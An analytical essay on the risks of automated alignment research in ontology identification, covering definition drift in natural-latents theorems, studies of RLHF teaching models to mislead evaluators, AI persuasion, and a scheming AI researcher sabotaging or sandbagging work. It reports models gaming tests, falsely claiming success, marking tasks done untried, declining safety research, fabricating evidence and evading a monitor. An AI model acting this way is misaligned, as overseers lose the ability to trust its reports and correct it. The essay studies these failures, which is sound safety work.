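Wentworth had sometimes hedged about whether an abstraction is a summary of the system or a hidden variable that the summary estimates. In a gas, for example, the average energy of the particles in one chunk is a summary, and the temperature is the hidden variable. He expected the estimate to be so precise in typical systems that the difference wouldn't matter.

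The same difference appears in the theory of natural latents, which he developed with David Lorell. They define stochastic natural latents by the weaker redundancy condition and deterministic ones by the stricter condition. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, the post that introduced the stricter version, carefully notes in a footnote that "determined" means only that little uncertainty remains, and that this may not imply other things readers might take the word to mean.

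In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell wrote two papers with the same title and different definitions. In March they asked when one agent's concepts can be "faithfully expressed in terms of" another's, and in September they asked when they are a function of the other's. The pair could easily mislead someone who cites the paper by title, but Wentworth and Lorell made the change openly. They explained that the stochastic version had needed an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. They had kept it for generality, and dropped it because they believed they had just proved that it made little difference.

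### The theorem that failed and came back

That proof was *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which Wentworth and Lorell published in August 2025 after four months of work. The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The theorem is that any system with an approximate stochastic natural latent also has a deterministic one that is almost as good. Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward".

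It relied on a step from another post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. That post claimed that if a latent is approximately recoverable from each of two parts, replacing it with a fresh draw based on one part alone increases the redundancy error at most ninefold. To prove this, Wentworth and Lorell scaled all the errors down until they were tiny, then used an approximation that works when two distributions are nearly equal. But the scaling shrinks the probabilities as well as the differences between them. If two distributions give an event probabilities of 2% and 1%, scaling might turn these into 0.02% and 0.01%. The difference is now tiny, but one probability is still twice the other, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the errors, depends on that ratio.

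In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a case where the error grew more than tenfold, and later one where it had no limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests but had attributed them to rounding errors. Gillen thought the same at first and spent a day looking for the bug. Wentworth and Lorell publicly confirmed the problem and posted updates as they worked. They soon put the chance above 80% that it was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

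One of their ideas was to change how they measured error. Two weeks later, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved a similar result using the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The new measure penalizes a model much less for underestimating rare events. If something happens 1% of the time and a model gives it a one-in-a-trillion chance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.32 bits and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.005. A theft from the vault could be such an event. A reader also objected to the change because the original measure represents how much worse predictions get when they come from the wrong model, and that loss is supposed to push different minds towards the same concepts.

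Lorell asked whether switching to the new measure was a problem, wrote that he and Wentworth weren't sure, and called for a better justification of whichever measure they used. If he had instead announced that "approximately natural" now meant the new measure, the switch would have been narrowing.

In August 2026, Lorell published *Redux*, a new proof of the main theorem that uses the original measure. He had spent about a month working with language models, which produced a proof that Lean could check but that he didn't consider fit for human readers. It guarantees a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. A year earlier, he and Wentworth had thought the factor was nine.

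If two parts share one bit of information, a constant can serve as a "latent" with a total error of one bit. In that case, the theorem is informative only if the stochastic latent's error is below 1/1,771, or about 0.0006 bits. Others have since reported lowering the factor from 1,771 to 698 and then to 96, which raises the threshold to about 0.01 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest the true factor is close to two. The claim has survived under its old name and definitions, but for now it supports much less than it seemed to in 2025.

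Wentworth and Lorell also found one failure themselves. They had expected to prove that two agents who almost agree in their predictions have nearly the same natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample built from two extreme cases. In one, two strings of a million random bits are identical, so the whole string is a natural latent. In the other, the strings are independent, so they share nothing. Mixing these cases in slightly different proportions produces two agents with almost the same predictions but very different latents. The September 2025 paper rules out the counterexample by assuming that the agents' predictions agree exactly. This narrows the claim, but the paper states the assumption, and one of its authors pointed out in the comments that they still had no general result for agents who only nearly agree.

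### Why critics ask for exact claims

Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that imprecision shifts work from the person making a claim to the critic, who has to refute each of the claim's many slightly different formal readings. For example, a sentence with three terms that each have three possible meanings has 27 readings. But a single counterexample refutes a formal claim, and everyone can then ask whether the claim can be fixed.

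In an exchange about one of Wentworth's earlier limit theorems, for example, a researcher offered a counterexample in which the same variable repeated forever. Wentworth replied that the variables had to be different. He may have meant this all along, but only then did the researcher realise that the theorem required infinitely many variables and so did not apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them.

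In reply to the general argument, Wentworth said that researchers should formalise a claim only when they have found the right formal version. Until then, a precise statement may just be a precise version of the wrong idea, and he didn't think it important to help people find mistakes in details he expected to replace. One of his critics sympathised but favoured more precision than Wentworth did, because people can also think about important problems for years without producing anything others can use.

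The events of 2025 mostly support the critics. Gillen and Harwood could refute the resampling theorem with one numerical example because the theorem contained a number. The discussion of *Redux* includes an even quicker refutation. A commenter wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent explains at least as much of the dependence as the stochastic one and its redundancy error is at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. Another commenter posted a counterexample from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

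X is a fair bit, and Y is a copy of it with a 10% chance of error. The stochastic latent reveals X 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. It explains 1% of the dependence and has a redundancy error of about 0.005 bits. A constant doesn't qualify because it explains none of the dependence, and every other deterministic latent has an error of at least 0.469 bits, which is 100 times as much. That factor grows without limit as the chance of revealing X approaches zero. The first commenter agreed that the conjecture was false and went on to study a weaker one.

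### Keeping a dated list

Reviewers can keep a dated list of definitions and claims, noting which definition each claim relies on. When a definition changes, they check every old claim under the new definition and mark it as proved again, weakened, withdrawn or unknown. The warning sign is the number of claims that papers still cite as if nothing had changed, even though the claims no longer hold or nobody has rechecked them.

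This can be routine work. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* returns to the main theorem of the two 2025 papers and proves it separately for stochastic and deterministic latents. The list would also have been useful in October 2025. The September paper's theorems didn't depend on the broken proof, but the argument that the stricter definition lost little generality did, and it remained unproven until August 2026.

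The history above contains six claims or methods that failed or became weaker: the linear approximation, the low-dimensional summaries, the first redundancy theorem, the exponential-family proof, the resampling theorem and the theorem that depended on it. None of them disappeared without notice, but a list compiled later from published corrections can't show how many other claims were quietly dropped. To count those, reviewers have to record claims when researchers make them.

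It also matters whether the researcher or a reviewer discloses a problem. Wentworth was open about the problems with low-dimensional summaries, the redundancy theorem and the exponential-family proof, but he conceded the first in reply to Chan, Lang and Jenner, and they reported the other two after talking to him. Without their review, someone relying on his 2022 update would have believed that the exponential-family proof existed. An automated researcher may produce far more papers than anyone can review this carefully.

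Reviewers shouldn't count every withdrawal against a researcher. Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for settling one of their conjectures and said they might pay part of it for a counterexample. Researchers who invite counterexamples will have more recorded failures than researchers whose claims are too vague to fail. The list therefore needs a separate count of claims that nobody can check because they don't specify a definition.

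### How an automated researcher could drift

An AI system could change its definitions without trying to hide anything. Suppose each paper comes from a model that starts with a fresh context and sees only a few earlier papers. Its training data may define abstractions variously as information at a distance, as redundancy, as minimal latents and as both kinds of natural latent. The model might take the conclusion that "natural latents can be translated" from one paper and a looser definition from another, because the looser one makes its result easier to prove. The next model then cites both. If each paper had a 95% chance of keeping the definition unchanged, the definition would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 papers. Reviewers who prefer positive results would make this worse by favouring whichever definition made the proof work.

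This is an inference about how such systems might behave, and the 95% is illustrative. But commenters on *Redux* describe similar changes within single projects. One had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a proof easier. Another used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem from two parts to any number, checked the formal definitions and was happy with them. He then noticed that the proof covered latents recoverable from all the parts but one, when he had meant latents recoverable from each part alone. These conditions are the same for two parts and differ only when there are more, where a person familiar with the old theorem might not think to check. He later reported proofs for both versions.

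A shared Lean library would catch some of this drift. If someone changes a definition in the library, every theorem that uses it has to pass the checker again, and proofs that depended on the old wording fail. But a model can add a second definition with a similar name and leave the first untouched. *Redux* had a better safeguard. Before Lorell posted the proof, another researcher had written his own formal version of the conjecture without AI. A small amount of extra code connected it to the AI-written version, so he didn't have to trust the AI-written definitions.

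Reviewers could do the same for claims about the vault by writing down what "the diamond" means and what should happen in the photograph test before an automated researcher starts work. If the researcher later needs a different definition, it can propose one, and the reviewers can add it to the list with a new date and rerun the old tests.

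## Does AI-produced research become persuasive faster than it gains evidence?

The fourth warning sign is that a theory becomes more persuasive without gaining evidence. A well-written theory of the SmartVault's diamond can convince readers before anyone has run a test, and a second draft that adds no evidence can convince more of them. Writing down the photograph test in advance also helps reviewers resist a good argument that hasn't been tested.

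Nobody appears to have measured this in ontology identification. The evidence comes from studies and observations of AI systems doing other tasks and of people reading AI output on other subjects. It ranges from a randomised trial to one researcher's impressions.

### How training on approval selects errors

People can't rate everything a model writes during training, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training makes the first model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training uses only the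 reward model's score. If people usually miss a certain kind of error, the reward model doesn't learn to penalise it, so training doesn't discourage it.

Suppose an automated ontology researcher writes 100 theories of the vault. Forty are sound, 40 contain an error that reviewers usually notice, such as a broken step in a proof, and 20 contain one that they usually miss, such as mistaking the diamond's appearance for the diamond. Reviewers approve all the sound theories, 10% of those with a noticeable error and 90% of those with a hidden one, which makes 40 + 4 + 18 = 62 approvals. If training gives the next batch the same mix as the approved theories, about 65 of the next 100 will be sound, 6 will have a noticeable error and 29 a hidden one, and reviewers will approve about 91.

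The research has improved, since 65 theories are now sound, up from 40. But more theories have hidden errors than before, and these make up over four-fifths of the wrong ones. Reviewers who now rarely see a mistake could easily conclude that the theories are nearly always right.

The outcome is worse if reviewers find sound theories harder to like, perhaps because those theories need unfamiliar terms. If reviewers approved 80% of the sound theories and 90% of those with hidden errors in each round, the theories with hidden errors would outnumber the sound ones after six rounds. These numbers are invented, but whichever type reviewers approve more often will make up a growing share of the surviving theories.

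Human researchers also want approval, and their errors survive review in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI systems, because training optimises their work for approval more strongly. They also expect AI systems to make some mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being evaluated.

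### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

The most direct evidence comes from a trial that compared ratings of research ideas before and after they were carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took ideas from an earlier study, in which reviewers had rated the ideas of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than those of human experts. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out one randomly assigned idea each, 24 from the agent and 19 from people. The researchers didn't know whether their idea came from the agent or a person, and they could adjust the details of the experiments but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper about it. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

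The average scores, out of 10, were as follows:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them, but their scores then fell significantly more on every measure. This shows that the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. The human ideas finished ahead, but the trial doesn't establish that they were better, because their lead isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once.

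The reviewers' comments suggest why. When they had only a proposal, they often assumed that the experiments would work. One wrote that an AI idea would deserve acceptance at any conference if its experiments worked, but admitted that this was hard to predict. Once they had results, reviewers noticed missing comparisons, poorly chosen metrics and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

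The AI proposals also called for more than the researchers could deliver. One called for native speakers of many languages to rate a model's output, and a reviewer of the proposal praised this plan. The researcher who carried it out replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced planned human studies in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but excluding those six didn't change the main result.

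Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so proposals that reviewers found more exciting tended to produce less exciting projects.

All the ideas in the trial were for new ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so current systems may have a smaller gap or none. But the trial's main lesson is that reviewers can overrate a proposal before it is tested, and this probably applies to ontology identification too. Nobody can run the experiment that would test a theory of what represents the diamond in an incomprehensible plan, so reviewers could only score it as a proposal.

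### Why more claims persuade more people

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their mind on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

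They randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most persuasive strategy, providing a lot of facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with so few strategies the uncertainty is large (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99).

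One part of the study closely resembles training on approval. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, a language model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. With this method, two open-weight models became 2.3 points more persuasive and made about one more checkable claim per conversation. The smaller of the two became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained only 0.6 points on average.

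The researchers then checked 466,769 claims from the conversations. About 81% were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. The reward model's only target was the change in people's opinions, so it gave true claims no advantage over equally persuasive false ones.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that the number of claims accounted for much of the AI systems' advantage over skilled human persuaders and also predicted which of those humans did better. When the researchers constrained the AI systems, participants rated their arguments as weaker and reported learning less, but did not give them lower ratings for qualities such as empathy.

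It isn't clear how much of this applies to researchers reading papers. The participants were members of the public in short conversations, and an expert who spends days on a paper might be harder to persuade. There is also nothing wrong with changing someone's mind by giving them true information. The worry is that a theory of ontology identification could contain many true claims that have no bearing on the central one. A paper with eight theorems, five toy examples and a literature survey gives readers much more to agree with than a paper with one theorem, even if neither has a test that distinguishes the diamond from its picture. Nobody seems to have tested whether researchers respond to this extra material the way the participants responded to facts about politics.

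### Training with a reviewer who can't check

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

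For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in turn, one trained on people's judgements of this kind of argument and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table gives the results for evaluators judging the model before and after RLHF.

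| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before | Evaluators' error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers hardly became more accurate in any of the three cases. With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. After RLHF, the question-answering models made up evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage. The programming models wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for.

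This would be strong evidence for the mechanism, but other researchers later found problems in the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reward models were never given the passage, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was right. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the answer in about 87% of cases. In those cases, the model could improve its reward only by sounding better.

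Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but let both models see the whole passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it didn't become less accurate as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retest the other reward model or the programming task, where they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect.

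Wen and colleagues replied, in the forum version of the critique, that they had left out the passage to imitate real reviewers, who don't have time to check a long text against every answer. They said they had not rewarded deception or told the model to deceive, so they still regard the result as unintended. They added that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper doesn't mention these choices, though they still find the general risk plausible.

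The 2024 experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It may be more relevant to ontology identification, because a reviewer without a correctness criterion is much like a reward model without the passage. The reviewer can judge whether an argument about the diamond is coherent, but can't compare it with the correct answer. In the repaired experiment, the grader could check answers, and training on its scores made the model more accurate. But the version with cut passages shows that a grader that can't check answers doesn't always produce a misleading model. Researchers would have to test an automated ontology researcher to find out which result it resembles.

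### Two papers that failed to persuade

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which experts did not accept bad AI-written papers. If AI-written research always looked better than it was, experts should sometimes accept such papers. The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

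For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for the conference, with $3,000 for its own use of the model and separate funds for computing. An author of the original paper then graded the result. Both graders were also co-authors of the study.

The graders rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. Their literature reviews impressed the graders, who also found the first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and quickly gave them up. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful, which its grader, Viet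 Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

The agents could ask for reviews from another AI system that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until they could describe the papers as honest. This made the claims easier to defend but didn't supply the missing evidence. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

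Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents hiding or misrepresenting experiments to make a result look better, and found no significant cases. The agents started with attractive positive claims and gave them up when the experiments failed. Assistant agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. In a survey beforehand, seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected selective reporting.

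This is evidence against the warning sign, although two papers can't show how common the behaviour is. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have influenced the design. They reran one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw most of the same failures, but the agent again reported a negative result honestly.

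The graders had spent months on the same questions, so they knew what a good answer looked like. Nobody has that advantage in ontology identification. But several of their objections should carry over because they didn't depend on knowing the answer. For example, a reviewer can still notice that a theorist chose the test cases by hand or generalised from a few failed attempts. A competent, well-tested account of the wrong pattern might still convince reviewers.

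The papers were also hard to read, and the researchers had to ask the agents to rewrite them more clearly. Even then, one grader found the paper he graded "dense and heavily hedged". People can judge writing fairly easily, so developers will probably improve it sooner than the agents' choice of experiments. If so, the next version of a bad paper may be much more convincing.

### Overselling and cheating on hard tasks

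Ryan Greenblatt gives a less favourable account in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). It describes his own experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he admits that his use is unusual. He often gives models very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and leaves them to work unsupervised for a long time.

He found that the models often skipped the difficult parts of a task and reported success, sometimes with a long list of what they had done. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle interruptions. The model wrote new versions of most functions but never made the program use them. The old tests still passed because they ran the old code, and the model called this an "additive approach". When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it admitted that it hadn't. In his experience, the models seldom lie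 outright but often leave out what a reader most needs to know.

Greenblatt writes that the models are worse at conceptual tasks and writing, where they seem barely to try and often feel as though they are "just bullshitting". He suspects this has partly separate causes from the overselling. He doesn't report a controlled comparison, so he can't distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of ability. But an automated ontology researcher would mostly do this kind of work.

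He also used separate AI systems as reviewers. They were mostly accurate on straightforward work, but persuasive write-ups sometimes fooled them, even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Their assessments could correlate poorly with actual progress, partly because attempts that cheated looked better despite achieving less. He resolved about 80% of one issue and 50% of another by tailoring instructions and reviews to the particular problem.

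Greenblatt suspects that training on poorly graded tasks rewarded the models for appearing to succeed, and he doesn't think they were carrying out a plan. He gave a 70% chance that within a year the problems he described would be greatly reduced on tasks of similar relative difficulty, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts disagree and programs can't check the answer. Ontology identification is one of those tasks, so the optimistic part of his forecast may not apply to it.

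The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study used a later model, Opus 4.8, and were more honest about their results. They also had instructions to check their assistants' work, and they repeatedly consulted a reviewer. The difference in honesty could come from the model, the instructions or the task.

Companies measure the most obvious kind of false success with programming tasks that are impossible to complete properly. No honest solution passes the tests, so any apparent success must involve cheating. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), which found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts by default. They also cite OpenAI's published results, in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task 29% of the time. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they can't be used to compare the models'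 honesty. According to Greenblatt, Claude Mythos Preview cheated in about 20% of attempts even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

These figures don't describe the newer models both companies have since released. They also don't measure the rate of cheating on ordinary work, because a model can succeed at these tasks only by cheating. But finding the diamond in a trained network might also be impossible. If no single pattern in the network represents the diamond, the right answer is to say so. A reviewer might accept a model's false claim to have found one, whereas a programming test immediately reveals a false claim of success.

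### Chatbot breakthroughs and fresh reviewers

People without scientific training have also come to believe, after long conversations with chatbots, that they have made major discoveries. In August 2025, the *New York Times* described a recruiter near Toronto who had talked to ChatGPT for three weeks and thought that he and the chatbot had invented a new kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked whether the work was real, and ChatGPT assured him that it was. When he described the work to Google's Gemini, it replied that the work was extremely unlikely to be real.

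Greenblatt connects such cases, often called "AI psychosis", with his own experience of projects that seemed to be going well until he checked them. He thinks some of the causes may be the same, but attributes many of the extreme cases to chatbots going along with the user's mood, especially older models such as GPT-4o. These cases show that a person can become very confident in a theory through conversation alone. They don't show how often this happens, because newspapers don't cover people who notice the mistake early. Most researchers would also show their work to colleagues much sooner, but in a field as small as ontology identification, a researcher may have few colleagues who can judge it.

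Gemini's reply suggests that showing the work to a model that took no part in producing it could be an easy safeguard. But when the *Times* had other chatbots continue the original conversation from partway through, they were about as encouraging as ChatGPT, so a new model may help only if it doesn't see the conversation. The reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study saw only the finished paper and was consistently sceptical, but it was still too generous. It mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts thought clearly deserved rejection.

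*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that AI reviewers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts. Such reviewers could rate a technically correct theory highly even if it repeats an old framework under a new name.

A sceptical answer is useful only if the reviewer would have judged good work differently. Kirgis and colleagues note that both of their papers were bad, so they can't say whether the AI reviewer recognised this or would have rejected anything. In mathematics or machine learning, researchers could test this by including papers that experts know to be good. For ontology identification, they could include correct and faulty proofs, or experiments on small networks whose workings they understand. But they have no correct theory of a large model's ontology to include, so they couldn't tell whether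 the reviewer would recognise one.

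## Could a scheming researcher exploit the missing criterion?

Every problem described so far could arise with an AI system that has nothing to hide. But a scheming system, one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, could cause the same problems on purpose. Ontology identification would suit it unusually well, because nobody has an agreed test for a finished theory. The worry can be written as an argument with four premises:

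1. The automated ontology researcher has a hidden objective, which it can advance if people accept a false theory.
2. It can foresee which theories people will accept.
3. No test exposes the false theory before people rely on it.
4. People act on the theory, for example by letting it decide which of the SmartVault's plans are safe.

If all four are true, the researcher can influence what happens in the vault by choosing what people believe about the diamond. Nobody appears to have caught an AI system doing this, and few AI systems do this kind of research. The evidence comes from tests of AI systems on other tasks, and the rest of the argument is reasoning about systems that don't exist yet.

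### Approval, tests and decisions

An AI system could plausibly foresee what people will accept, because training on approval rewards that skill. Current systems aren't reliably good at it, though. For example, the agents that wrote the two NeurIPS papers trusted their most lenient reviewer too much. Approval may also be unusually hard to predict in this field because, as Carlsmith points out, people disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

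A schemer would also have to know which theory serves its objective. Without a correctness criterion, it may know no better than its reviewers which theory is right, but it may not need to know. If it wants the vault's owners to approve a certain plan, any theory that makes the plan look safe will do.

The premise that no test exposes a false theory is only partly true. Staged cases such as the photograph over the lens would expose some false theories, and each new case leaves a scheming researcher with fewer that would pass. But people need the theory for plans they don't understand, and they can't stage those plans as tests.

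People could choose to use a theory only as a source of ideas for experiments, and never as grounds for approving a plan, but this may be hard to keep up. Bowkis and colleagues describe a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one isn't scheming, while the human researchers gradually come to resemble a funding body reading the results of a grant. If the first agents are scheming and people wrongly clear them, those agents can undermine the research on their successors.

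*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses methods for recognising strategic deception without waiting for a system to misbehave. A detector that reads a network's internals has to find whatever in the network corresponds to the human concept of deceiving someone, which is the SmartVault problem with "deception" in place of "diamond". A scheming ontology researcher could therefore end up writing the theory that people use to look for schemers. Smith and colleagues don't discuss that possibility, but they do find that a test is missing here too, because researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest and so can't tell whether a detector works.

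### Misleading work and withheld work

Carlsmith distinguishes sabotaging research, such as by handing in a misleading theory, from sandbagging, which is handing in mediocre work, or none, despite being able to do better. Reviewers who could recognise every false theory would be safe from sabotage, but they might still not get a true theory if the researcher was sandbagging.

To notice sandbagging, reviewers need some idea of what the system could have done. They have very little basis for judging this in ontology identification, because the field is tiny, nobody knows how quickly a capable researcher should make progress, and there may be no single pattern to find. An AI system that withheld good work would look much like one that was stuck on a hard problem. However, a system can only deliberately withhold a good theory if it can recognise one, and the missing criterion may make that difficult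 for it too.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often openly declined to help with safety research they considered inappropriate, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself. When a model refuses openly, people can at least see what is missing. But when the models worked without a user, both often called the tool for marking a task complete before attempting the task.

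Evaluation also has to meet a higher standard if the researcher might be scheming. In Carlsmith's comparison, a manager reviewing employees' work may catch honest mistakes and attempts to win a good performance review, but miss sabotage by someone who wants the company to fail. A system that only seeks approval will reveal its willingness to cheat if a test rewards cheating, whereas a saboteur may not cheat even then, and may plan to stay undetected long after the review. Scientists have rarely faced this problem, because theories such as the aether weren't designed to survive their experiments.

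Success in other fields is also less reassuring if a system may be scheming. Developers who learn to get reliable biology from systems that aren't scheming have some reason to expect the same methods to work for alignment research, but a schemer might do excellent biology and still sabotage alignment research. The gains that AI agents made on ten measurable alignment failures, and the recent proofs in mathematics, would then be weaker evidence of how such systems would behave in ontology identification. Carlsmith considers it very dangerous to use suspected schemers for alignment research at all, and is more hopeful about getting safe work from them where experiments or formal methods can check it. By that reasoning, ontology identification is among the last tasks they should be given.

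### One paper, three explanations

Suppose an automated researcher writes a paper in which "the diamond" means the object itself in the definitions but its appearance on camera in the main proof. The researcher may have lost track of the definition. It may have noticed the problem but stopped working once the proof went through. Or it may want the vault's owners to trust the camera. The paper could be identical in each case, so reviewers who have only the paper can't tell which explanation is right.

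The other warning signs can't show intent either. They can suggest that something is wrong with a line of research, but human researchers produced 19 measures of redundancy, and a flawed theorem about natural latents stood for two months, without anyone trying to deceive.

Even an error that looks deliberately placed is weak evidence of deceit. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a forum post from early 2025, Abram Demski describes asking language models to solve technical problems. They gave him plausible-looking proofs that assumed the conclusion in one of the steps. This puzzled him because valid steps are common in the mathematics that models learn from, so he would have expected mostly valid steps that failed to reach the conclusion. A deceiver would hide the gap this way, but Demski suspects that training leads models to be convincing and to use motivated reasoning.

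Smith and colleagues explain what it would take to identify strategic deception. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without considering what its owner believes. Only the third case, a poker player who bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, is strategic deception. One way to distinguish a strategy from a learned habit is to change the audience. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably just a habit.

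One of their examples is close to automated research. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, using data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or a reflex that training happened to reward. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the task was so narrow, but they say finding out would take further investigation. The same question would arise about an ontology researcher that wrote more confidently wherever its reviewers couldn't check its claims.

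With an AI system, researchers can vary the prompt and see whether its behaviour depends on what it has reason to think its audience believes. Smith and colleagues warn that even this may not settle the matter, because a language model's beliefs and goals could be underdetermined. Reading the system's papers more closely is no substitute for these experiments.

A capable schemer might also show none of the four signs. It could offer a single framework, keep the definitions fixed, write modestly and make predictions that come true but don't matter. For example, it might correctly predict which ordinary footage activates a pattern, when the diamond theory and the appearance theory both predict the same result. The signs are therefore more likely to appear in a careless system's work than in a careful schemer's, so their absence is weak evidence that a system is honest.

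### The dispute over evidence of scheming

People disagree about whether any current model has a hidden objective. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that models were actively scheming. He also doubted that alignment research requires systems with long-term goals, since each system could work on a limited task. But he says he has encountered people who think any AI system capable of serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default.

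Several papers have reported that models underperform on purpose, disable oversight or resist being shut down. Some of the sharpest critics of this work are at the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs many such tests itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the work to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes until the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed all his recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the animal.

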